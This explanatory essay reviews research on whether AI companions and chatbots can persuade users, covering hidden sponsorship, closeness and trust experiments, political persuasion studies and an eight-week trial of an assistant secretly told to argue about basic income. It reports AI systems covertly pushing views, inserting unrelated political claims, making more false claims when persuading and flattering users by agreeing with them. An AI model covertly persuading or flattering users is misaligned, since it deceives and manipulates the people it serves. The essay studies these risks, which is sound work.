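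People who recognize a persuasion tactic do not always resist it. In Friestad and Wright's theory, people use their knowledge of persuasion to pursue their own goals, and a customer who spots a sales tactic may still decide that a jacket is worth the price. People also have to be able to use what they know. In experiments on sales encounters, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani (2000) found that mentally occupied customers were less likely than detached observers to suspect a salesperson whose motive was not obvious. Someone telling a companion about their troubles is probably more like the occupied customer.

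Some evidence suggests that users notice bias in chatbots. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, which drew immediate attention. The assistant in the eight-week experiment was far more restrained, but its users still rated it slightly more biased than a comparison group rated an unmodified version. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could gain more influence only by raising politics more often or arguing harder, and that either would make the effort easier to detect and might drive users away.

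The loss of customers is the least certain step in this argument. Users said they were less inclined to continue, but they sent about as many messages as the comparison group, and their trust in the platform was no lower. The researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week, which would have hidden some departures. A person attached to a companion might also put up with more bias than someone using an unfamiliar assistant.

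Recognition may not protect people much, either. In the same study, people who had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income rated the chatbot's likelihood of trying to persuade them 1.55 SD higher than people who discussed autumn with a chatbot did. Yet this obvious attempt changed far more minds than the hidden one. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) suggests one reason. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that some believed was a chatbot and others believed was a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind.

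These findings are about people who recognise an argument, not people who recognise that someone has paid for it. A user may believe that a chatbot arguing forcefully for basic income is sincerely trying to inform them, and react quite differently on learning that a lobby group paid for the argument.

### The case for labelled advertising

OpenAI made the companies' case for advertising in January 2026, when it announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test advertisements for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It argued that advertising would let more people use its tools with fewer limits, and that useful advertisements could help small businesses and new brands find customers. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers.

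The argument about access is serious. AI is costly to run, and many people cannot or will not pay a monthly subscription. The Ark Invest estimate worries Muldoon and Parke, but it also suggests that sponsors could pay for a service that poorer users would otherwise have to buy or do without.

Advertising can also tell people things they want to know. Lee Benham's *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses* (1972) found that Americans paid about a quarter more for glasses in states that banned advertising them than in states that did not. The states may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that people pay less when they can compare prices. Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang's *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (2024) provides more direct evidence from an experiment with 3.3 million participants, in which a search engine made advertisements less prominent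 for a random subset. People who saw more prominent advertising used the search engine more, which is hard to explain if they found the advertisements only a nuisance. More prominent advertising also sent more visitors to newer websites.

With labelled advertising, Robin could still have discussed Dana's rent, her sister's spare room and the chance of haggling with the landlord, with a marked advertisement for the loan underneath. Dana would then have known who was trying to sell her something. Most people already accept this arrangement on search engines. Open advertising might also make hidden sponsorship less attractive, because a company that earns a lot from labelled advertisements would have more to lose if users caught it hiding others.

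But Dana would have to take the company's word that the answer is independent. She can tell from a label what is an advertisement, but not whether the company has trained Robin to keep people talking or to spend longer on subjects that advertisers pay for. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, saw the same problem in 1998, when they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users. They went on to build the world's largest such business, so the comparison with search does not prove that the incentive is harmless.

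Companies disagree about this. In *Claude is a space to think* (2026), Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of advertisements, arguing that even ads shown separately from Claude's answers would give the company a reason to maximise the time people spend talking to Claude. Anthropic was also promoting Claude against a rival's product, but its argument about incentives doesn't depend on its motives.

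### What each view concedes

Velez and colleagues accept that small effects could matter in a close election. They also acknowledge that their users had known the assistant for only four weeks before the persuasion began, and that a determined company could train a model to persuade instead of just giving it instructions. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) expects AI to leave most people's political habits much as they are, but warns that a regime that controls AI's development could build its preferred narratives into the technology.

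In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". When the company announced its advertising test, it excluded users it believed to be under 18 and kept advertisements away from topics such as mental health and politics. In doing so, it conceded that a label is not enough for every user or conversation.

The sceptics and the companies also disagree. Advertisers will pay only if chatbots can affect what people do, and they are betting that people who recognise an advertisement will still respond to it. If the sceptics are right that noticing persuasion drives users away, advertising will be less profitable than the companies hope. Both could be right if persuasion works differently in politics than in shopping.

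### Five questions that evidence can settle

1. *Does a relationship make a chatbot's advice more persuasive?* Harari and Erickson think it does. Sceptics suspect that the strength of the argument matters more, but the eight-week experiment used a general assistant rather than a companion, so it cannot decide the point.

2. *How often do sponsored messages reach people, and can targeting make up for their rarity?* Those who fear companions expect them to choose the right person and moment. Sceptics expect few openings, at least in politics, and Simon notes that personalising arguments added little in a very large British experiment. Advertisers need enough openings to make the business worthwhile.

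3. *Does hidden promotion sell more than labelled advertising?* If the two sell equally well, companies have little reason to hide the sponsor. If hidden promotion sells much more, every company that labels its advertisements gives up money by doing so.

4. *Do users notice slanted answers, and do they then leave?* Sceptics rely on both, while Erickson and Barcay expect users to miss the slant. Ratings of bias can answer only half of the question, and the rest requires records of whether people actually stop using the chatbot.

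5. *Do answers stay the same when advertisers pay for the service?* OpenAI promises that they will, and Barcay expects the pursuit of revenue to change them. Outsiders could compare answers to the same requests with and without a sponsor, or before and after a company starts to sell advertising.

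## Does a relationship make an AI more persuasive?

Closeness, trust and persuasion are different things. Closeness is a feeling of connection, trust is a belief that someone is honest or competent enough to rely on, and persuasion is a change in what a person thinks or does because of what they have heard. Dana, the invented user, could feel close to Robin and trust what it tells her about her landlord, but still ignore its advice about the loan. The same happens between people. Many people love a brother but would never follow his investment tips, and many trust an accountant they don't feel close to.

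Experiments show that people come to feel close to chatbots and often trust them. Researchers have barely tested whether closeness makes a chatbot's advice more persuasive, and there is little sign so far that it does. Those who fear AI companions expect it to, because they think people will trust a chatbot they feel close to and be more easily persuaded by it as a result.

### How close people come to feel

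*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied an AI's warmth in measured steps. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, that pushes those numbers towards relationship-seeking replies. Adding the vector to the open model Llama 3.1 made it claim feelings and experiences of its own and take a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers also added and subtracted half the vector, which gave them five versions including the unaltered model. A system prompt can also ask for warmth, but users can talk a chatbot out of such instructions, and a prompt has no natural unit for adjusting warmth in small steps.

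They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census, to one version of the model. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers separately randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or British policy debates, and whether the model had access to their earlier chats.

The warm versions raised separation distress, the sadness people felt when conversations ended, by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale compared with the cold versions. Reliance rose by 2.7 points. This measure covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using information it had given. Participants did not find the warm versions more helpful, but they saw them as more like a friend and less like a tool, by 14.5 points. The average participant still leaned towards "tool".

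Most of these effects peaked at the half-step of added warmth and were weaker at the full step, where the model's displays of emotion seem to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28 on their scale. Ordinary assistants, though not sold as companions, were therefore already more than halfway to the level of warmth at which most of the effects peaked.

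The increase in reliance is the result closest to persuasion, and it is small. It would probably be even smaller compared with an ordinary assistant, because the researchers deliberately made the comparison versions cold. The topic made a bigger difference. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy, and the gap widened over the month. Part of this gap may exist simply because personal conversations, such as one about a quarrel with a sister, give people more advice they can use right away than policy debates do.

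In the trial's first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to 4. Separation distress grew over the same period, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. This suggests that people can become reluctant to give up a companion they no longer much enjoy. That reluctance helps an operator keep subscribers, but it does not show that they believe what the companion tells them. In the trial's only behavioural test of attachment, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but the warm versions taken together did not significantly raise that share.

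Four weeks with an assigned chatbot is also mild compared with what committed users describe. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 101 Replika users to rate the closeness of eight relationships, from a stranger to a close relative, by choosing among pictures of overlapping circles. On average, they felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. The order was the same when they rated whether they could count on each one "when things go wrong", which is nearer to trust.

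The survey's respondents were volunteers from Reddit forums devoted to Replika, and 72 percent of them paid a monthly subscription. They felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to their favourite apps and brands, so they may have had unusually limited social lives. The survey shows how strong the bond can become in some people, but not how strong it is in the typical user. It also can't show whether Replika drew people away from their friends or attracted people who had few.

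Such users notice when their companion changes. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed the app's erotic role play without warning. De Freitas and colleagues found that negative posts on Replika forums rose from about 23 a day to about 141. Many users mourned as if they had lost the companion they knew. A sponsor would have to avoid making a companion act out of character, because the users most attached to it may be the quickest to notice. A favorable remark about a lender, though, is far easier to miss than the removal of erotic role play.

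In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 German students each exchange answers with a partner. The questions were designed to make strangers feel close quickly, and the researchers had collected the partner's answers in advance from either real students or a language model playing students. When the questions were personal and students believed that the partner was human, they felt closer to the AI (4.48 on a nine-point scale) than to the real people (3.85), apparently because the AI revealed more about itself.

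The researchers also told some students that their partner was an AI, whether or not it was. These students wrote shorter answers and ended up less close to their partner, at 3.72 against 4.17 for those who believed the partner was human, but their closeness still rose by about 1.0 point during the session, compared with 1.2 in the other group. Believing that the partner is an AI weakens the bond without preventing it, at least over 15 minutes and with a 2023 model that now looks primitive. The students also played a game in which they could entrust money to their partner, which would have been a good test of whether closeness brings trust. But almost half handed over the maximum, so the researchers could not compare the groups and dropped the analysis.

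### What repeated use adds

Lazarsfeld's opinion leaders earned their position over years, and Dana has talked to Robin for eight months. If a relationship makes an AI more persuasive, people should take its advice more readily as they get to know it, and perhaps even more readily if it knows them.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested both ideas in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no memory of earlier days. The second group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third group's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about their personality, hobbies and life events.

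Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day in every group, from an average of roughly four, and personalisation made no difference. People also became more willing to accept and act on the chatbot's suggestions as the days passed. But on the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the group whose chatbot knew nothing about them. The gap was 0.34 to 0.39 points, about as much as the unpersonalised group gained over all five days. The group whose chatbot had questionnaire profiles had mostly caught up by the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot seems presumptuous when it appears to know someone before they have built any rapport. That can't be the full explanation, because the chatbot with a memory had nothing stored on the first day. Its instructions to personalise replies may have changed its manner.

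One result points the other way. In a separate task at the end, people picked from the AI's suggestions for new uses of a household object, and those whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones. They accepted no more of the impossible ones, so the memory did not make them gullible. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

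No comparison group spent the five days without an AI, so the rise over time may reflect something other than a growing relationship. People may have learned to ask better questions, or found the later topics easier to act on. About a tenth of those who completed the first session did not finish the study, and they may have liked the chatbot least. The safest reading is that familiarity makes people somewhat more open to an AI's advice and that personal details add little. The finding on personal details matches the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where access to earlier chats had almost no effect on attachment.

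By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. They might therefore turn to it as they would to an opinion leader. But the chatbot was there to help each person with their own problem and didn't promote any view, so the study can't show whether promoting one would influence participants' opinions.

### Trust that moves nobody

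*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong et al., 2026) separated trust from persuasion more cleanly than the other studies here. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for a real £97 prize and asked how much of it each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

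People rated the AI 0.92 SD more trustworthy than the human advisers and its advice 0.91 SD more convincing, which are very large differences by the standards of psychology. Yet those who had talked to the AI gave an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who had talked to a person and £30.40 for those who had received no advice. The differences in giving were not statistically significant. If the AI had any effect, it probably made people slightly less generous.

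The transcripts help to explain this. The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and gave more facts and reasons, but it also endorsed what the person already wanted to do in 87 percent of conversations, against 47 percent for humans. When the researchers asked the same model how it would divide the prize itself, it gave all £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, its advice shifted towards what the person wanted, and it recommended giving an average of about £37, almost exactly what the human advisers recommended. Agreeing with people this often makes an adviser easy to trust, but it also limits the adviser's influence.

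The experiment shows that high ratings for trust and convincingness are poor evidence of persuasion, yet much of the worry about companions rests on such ratings. It does not show that a trusted AI cannot persuade, because nobody had told this one to raise or lower donations. A sponsor would have to override the AI's tendency to agree, and might lose some of the trust that came with it.

Warm language does not reliably produce trust either. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used a language model to write 2,240 conversations between imaginary users and chatbots. In most of them, the chatbot showed one companion-like behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings, describing its own emotions or claiming to be in a relationship with the user. The researchers then asked 628 Americans, and later 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria, to rate the chatbots.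 Both samples liked the companion-like chatbots slightly less than the plain ones and had slightly less confidence in them as sources of information. Claims of a romantic relationship ("my darling") lowered the ratings most.

But these people were reading a stranger's conversation. Pet names are embarrassing to overhear, and the person being called them may feel differently. The result applies best to someone meeting a companion for the first time, and it is consistent with Kirk and colleagues' finding that too much warmth puts people off.

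### When the AI has a side to argue

Two experiments assigned an AI a position to argue and varied how friendly or familiar it was. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) used a fictional city, Harborview, that was planning a flood barrier. The 407 British participants read a report in which experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. The participants decided whether to approve that budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant secretly instructed to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

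All participants got the same arguments, but presented in different ways. Half got a neutral tone, and the other half got greetings, emojis and praise for their questions. Half of each group also got explanations built around their job, studies or hobbies, so a nurse would read about flood barriers in terms of nursing.

The neutral assistant, which made no reference to the listener, shifted people furthest from the experts. Warmth alone reduced the shift by about 7 points, as did tailoring alone. An assistant that was both warm and tailored shifted people more than either, but 3.6 points less than the neutral one, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' decisions did not depend on the assistant's manner. With each assistant, between 54 and 60 percent of those who had approved the budget switched to rejecting it, while fewer than 10 percent of those who had rejected it switched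 to approving it.

This result doesn't show that warmth backfires. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, padded with comparisons that had nothing to do with floods. When Yazan and colleagues allowed for the length and readability of the answers, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer statistically significant. Emojis may also look out of place in a discussion of public spending. More importantly, participants had no relationship with the AI. The median participant finished the whole study in 12 minutes, while people may talk to a companion every evening for months. The experiment does show that an AI needs neither friendliness nor personal details to change many people's minds about an unfamiliar subject. A companion would therefore have to persuade people better than a plain chatbot does before anyone could credit the relationship.

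Participants' ratings may help explain why a closer relationship might not make an AI more persuasive. Those who thought the assistant more competent moved further from the experts. Among people who thought it equally competent, those who trusted it more emotionally moved less. Yazan and colleagues measured trust only after the decision, so these links may not be causal, but the second is the opposite of what we would expect if emotional bonds drove persuasion.

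The other experiment comes closer to a relationship and resembles a small-scale two-step flow. In Sasaki and Inaba (2025), *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, a chatbot urged 480 people in Japan to eat better. A quarter of them talked to it alone. The rest were joined by a second chatbot, Yuu, which played a fellow listener with doubts. In two of these three groups Yuu accepted the advice halfway through, and in the third it never did. To make Yuu more familiar, the researchers first gave two of the groups a short "icebreaker" chat with it about a habit such as sleep or exercise.

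| Group | Chat with Yuu first? | Does Yuu accept the advice? | Attitude change compared with the persuader alone (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, convinced peer | Yes | Yes | About 0.27 higher, not statistically significant |
| Unfamiliar, convinced peer | No | Yes | About 0.16 lower, not statistically significant |
| Familiar, unconvinced peer | Yes | No | 0.36 lower, statistically significant |

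When Yuu accepted the advice, people who had chatted with it beforehand changed their attitudes by 0.43 points more than people who had not. This is the best evidence so far that getting to know an AI can increase its influence. But even when people already knew Yuu and it accepted the advice, the persuader and Yuu together were not significantly more persuasive than the persuader alone. Yuu's clearest effect was to reduce attitude change when it stayed sceptical.

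Besides increasing familiarity, the icebreaker doubled the number of exchanges. It was also about a healthy habit, which may have made people more receptive to advice about food. The attitude measure would inflate the change in every group, because people first reported how they ate and afterwards how they would like to eat, but it should not favour one group over another.

If these results hold up, a relationship may affect how often someone returns to the AI with a decision to make more than it affects how convincing each argument is. Kirk and colleagues found that personal conversations raised reliance more than a warm manner did, and by the end of the DeepMind study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend. Dana's fondness for Robin would then be valuable to the lender mainly because it leads her to talk to Robin about moving. Harari's stronger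 claim, that intimacy itself changes minds, could still be true but has almost no experimental support.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomised a sponsored message among people with a long attachment to a companion they had chosen themselves.

| Study | How long participants had known the AI | Did they choose it? | Did it push a particular view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Existing users | Yes | No |
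| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | No | Not tested |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | No | No |
| Kleinert and colleagues | About 15 minutes | No | No |
| Maier and colleagues | About four minutes | No | No |
| Yazan and colleagues | Minutes | No | Yes |
| Sasaki and Inaba | Five or ten exchanges | No | Yes |

The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues came closer, but its users had not chosen their assistant.

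Researchers cannot randomly assign people a long-standing attachment to a companion, so they can instead recruit people who already have one and randomly choose which AI delivers the message. Suppose they find adults who have talked to the same companion most days for at least six months, and wait until each person asks about something they might buy, such as running shoes. The companion answers a random half of them, and the app passes the other half's questions to an unfamiliar chatbot that runs on the same model. Within each half, a random draw decides whether the reply favours a sponsor's brand or treats all brands alike. Everyone then receives a voucher and chooses a product.

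The effect of the relationship is a difference between two differences:

effect of the relationship = (companion with sponsor − companion without sponsor) − (unfamiliar chatbot with sponsor − unfamiliar chatbot without sponsor)

Each term is the share of people who choose the sponsor's brand. If 10 percent choose it without any promotion, 15 percent after an unfamiliar chatbot recommends it, and 20 percent after their own companion does, the relationship has added 5 percentage points. The companion could also do worse than the unfamiliar chatbot, if people who know it well notice that it is acting unusually.

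A companion has both a bond with the user and a store of facts about them, and either could make it persuasive. To separate the two, the researchers could add a third messenger, an unfamiliar chatbot that has the companion's notes on the user. If it sold as many shoes as the companion, the persuasion would come from the facts rather than the bond. The first-day results from the DeepMind study suggest that users might instead find this chatbot intrusive.

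Nobody has published such an experiment, partly because it would need so many participants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 5-point difference in the example, researchers would need about 1,500 long-term companion users in each of the four groups, or nearly 6,000 in total. Adding the third messenger would require more. Only an operator can easily reach that many users, and it could run the experiment as a routine product test with no obligation to publish the result.

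The harder problem with this experiment is ethical. Some participants would be lonely, and the researchers would have to tell them afterwards that someone had influenced what their companion said. The reaction to Replika's update suggests that this could hurt them. Participants could agree in advance that their companion might recommend a product for the study, without learning which one or when. But this would make everyone more suspicious, perhaps most of all of the companion they know best, so the result might understate how much a secret sponsor could influence people. Using harmless products and a small voucher would limit the harm from bad advice but wouldn't protect the relationship.

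Researchers may be able to test this without the operators. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, recruited 110 people who already used AI companions and had them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, participants saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. A university team could therefore build a chatbot, let companion users talk to it for a month, and then have it recommend something. The weakness of this design is that people can describe two chatbots in similar terms but care about only one.

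A cheaper test would build on the trial by Kirk and colleagues. In its last week, every version of the model could recommend the same product to a random half of its users. Because the trial assigned users to warm or cold models at random, any difference in how well the recommendation worked would come from the relationship-seeking. An experiment on existing companions cannot isolate that effect. The test would not show what happens after eight months with a companion that the user picked and named.

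## How far chatbots shift political views

When a chatbot argues for a policy in a single conversation, it typically moves people about 10 points towards its position on a 100-point scale of agreement, and more than half of that change can fade within a month. The hidden arguments in the eight-week experiment moved people only about a tenth as much as one open conversation did. A companion could drop hints for months, or wait until its user raised a subject and then argue at length.

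### One conversation about a policy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue. People who talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o (March 2025 version) moved 11.8 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation, and those who talked to xAI's Grok 3 moved 9.1 points further. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message that a model had written in advance.

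The study also assigned the models different strategies at random. Telling a model to use facts and evidence shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, a doorstep technique that relies on listening and sharing personal experiences, was less effective than the simple instruction, though it is probably the strategy closest to a companion's usual manner. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in effects between experimental conditions.

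Further training also made chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would change the user's mind most, and the chatbot sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as an older version of GPT-4o. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. A companion's operator would therefore not need a leading laboratory's best model to make the companion persuasive.

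Persuasive models also made more mistakes. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The errors do not seem to explain the persuasion, because a model told to invent information became no more convincing. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with every advantage they tested would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start, and that nearly a third of its claims would be inaccurate.

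A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* found similar fading. One conversation with a chatbot added about 13 percentage points to support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper tuition at state colleges, and about 5 points remained after five weeks. The effect of a video in which a teacher argued for the same policy faded at the same rate, so a chatbot's effect does not seem to last any longer than a person's.

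A comparison with skilled debaters helps explain why chatbots persuade so well. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research their topics. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. But the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, who moved views by 9.7 points.

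A companion that texts in short messages, as a friend would, therefore loses the advantage that lets AI persuade better than experts. It could still be about as persuasive as a very good human debater, and more persuasive than most people's friends.

### Which models persuade best

The next experiments measured the share of people who support a policy, which is closer to a vote than a rating of agreement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. In the first of two experiments, chatbots raised support for cheaper tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video in which a person argued for it. Chatbots that argued against a $15 minimum wage moved 13.6 percent of people, compared with 5.9 percent for a campaign advertisement. The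 second comparison is weaker because the advertisement's figure came from an earlier sample, which the researchers reweighted to resemble the new one.

The second experiment tested newer models on both sides of both issues, always against the participant's own view.

| Model | Average shift in the share supporting the chatbot's side (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 |
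| Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 |

The margins of error on these averages overlap, but the order was the same on both issues. All four models are now at least a year old.

These experiments also suggest that supplying facts does not always make a chatbot more persuasive. The instruction to supply evidence raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Without that instruction, GPT-5 often suggested concrete actions, such as calling a state representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with more of these suggestions. However, Chen and colleagues did not assign the suggestions at random, and a chatbot may make them mainly to people who already seem convinced.

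People in a survey have to sit through an advertisement, just as they have to sit through a conversation. The 12 academics and campaign practitioners consulted for the framework study gave a median estimate that 14 percent of a video advertisement's effect would remain outside a survey.

### Candidates and ballot measures

Opinions of presidential candidates move less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). Smithsonian Magazine reported that Trump supporters moved almost 4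 points towards Harris, while Harris supporters moved a little over 2 towards Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

A shift of a few points on such a scale rarely changes a vote. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 will almost certainly still vote for Trump. According to Nature Asia, the participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so these results concern open persuasion.

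The same approach had larger effects elsewhere. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved ratings of candidates by about 10 points. A smaller experiment in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, also found a double-digit shift. Most Americans had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump, on whom they had spent nearly a decade forming opinions. Dana, the invented user, has a rent cap on her ballot, which is more like the drugs measure. That similarity would help a landlords' association that wanted to buy influence through her companion.

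*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with a chatbot shifted people's opinions even when the chatbot was not instructed to persuade. An operator that wanted a neutral companion would therefore have to do more than avoid telling it to take sides.

### From opinions to actions

The experiments on friends and social media creators suggested that companions might be better at changing people's minds than at getting them to act, but new experiments on petitions are evidence against this.

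In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) assigned 14,779 British adults to talk with a chatbot for about seven minutes. The chatbot urged most of them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The rest discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

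The approach that relied on facts about the issue was among the best of eight at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. A chatbot free to mix all the approaches increased signatures by 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand. The extra signatures came mostly from people who had, so the chatbot got sympathisers to act, much as friends got people to vote when they already thought voting was a good thing.

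In the experiments with the debaters, AI was also more effective than professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, by a factor of more than three.

But the petition was on the next screen, whereas a voter has to remember the conversation days later, find the polling place and perhaps stand in a queue. None of these experiments measured turnout. The result is better evidence about requests a person can grant on the spot, such as the loan application Dana's companion recommends, than about voting.

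### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

All of these studies began by getting someone to talk about a chosen subject, which is expensive outside a survey. In the framework study, about $200 of Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk to its chatbot led to 55 conversations. If those conversations had been as persuasive as the ones in its surveys, each extra supporter would have cost $74.

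Velez and colleagues instead built a chatbot for everyday use and gave it a hidden instruction. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota in the summer of 2026, and 4,423 enrolled. The platform looked and worked like a commercial assistant, with web search, voice and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants could import a file of their preferences from the AI they normally used.

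For the first four weeks, everyone got the ordinary assistant and earned money for tasks such as planning a trip. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then divided 3,160 people at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- The hidden-persuasion group, of 1,422 people, got an assistant with secret instructions about universal basic income. It argued against the policy with supporters and for it with opponents.
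- The comparison group, of 1,106 people, kept the ordinary assistant.
- The open-persuasion group, of 632 people, also kept the ordinary assistant, but the final survey included one conversation with a chatbot that plainly argued against their view of basic income.

The secret instructions were deliberately mild. They told the assistant to add only a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation. If a closing paragraph about the policy looked forced, a second AI deleted it before the user saw it.

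In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion had moved views by 0.034 SD in the intended direction (95 percent confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069), or a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The weekly surveys had shown no effect and no sign of one building up. The single open conversation moved views by 0.36 SD, or about half a point.

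Weak models cannot explain the difference, because in a separate test, one open conversation about basic income shifted people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

### Where the factor of ten comes from

Many people in the hidden-persuasion group never met the argument, so their average understates what it did to those who did. The researchers counted people as reached if the assistant had argued its assigned side to them at least once. The secret instructions raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points. If the instructions had no effect on anyone else, the whole average effect must have come from that 51 percent:

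effect on the people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

Without rounding, the researchers' figure is 0.068.

| What people experienced | Change in views (SD) | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | 0.36 | |
| Hidden arguments, people reached | 0.068 | About five times smaller |
| Hidden arguments, everyone assigned to them | 0.034 | Two times smaller |

Limited reach therefore explains only a factor of about two in the gap. Even if the assistant had reached everyone, it would have shifted their views only about a fifth as far as one open conversation did, because a passing mention has little effect.

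The mentions were slight. In a typical conversation where the assistant brought up basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People to whom the assistant mentioned it had fewer than three such conversations on average. Many of the arguments against basic income also began by granting its benefits. Hidden persuasion moved supporters of the policy by only 0.022 SD and opponents by 0.057, yet the open conversation moved supporters more than opponents. Supporters were evidently persuadable, but the assistant had argued only weakly to them in the hidden condition.

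Some of the factor of five may be due to timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some users had last read a hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument within a day of that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. Taken at face value, this would mean that fading explains a factor of about two, and that the mentions being weaker explains the remaining factor of two and a half. But the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from people who don't. When the researchers widened the window to a week, the estimate fell to 0.087 SD.

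The effect of the open conversation would also have faded, to only about 0.14 SD after a month if it had followed the pattern of GPT-4o in 2025. Velez and colleagues had planned a follow-up survey that could have checked this, but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small.

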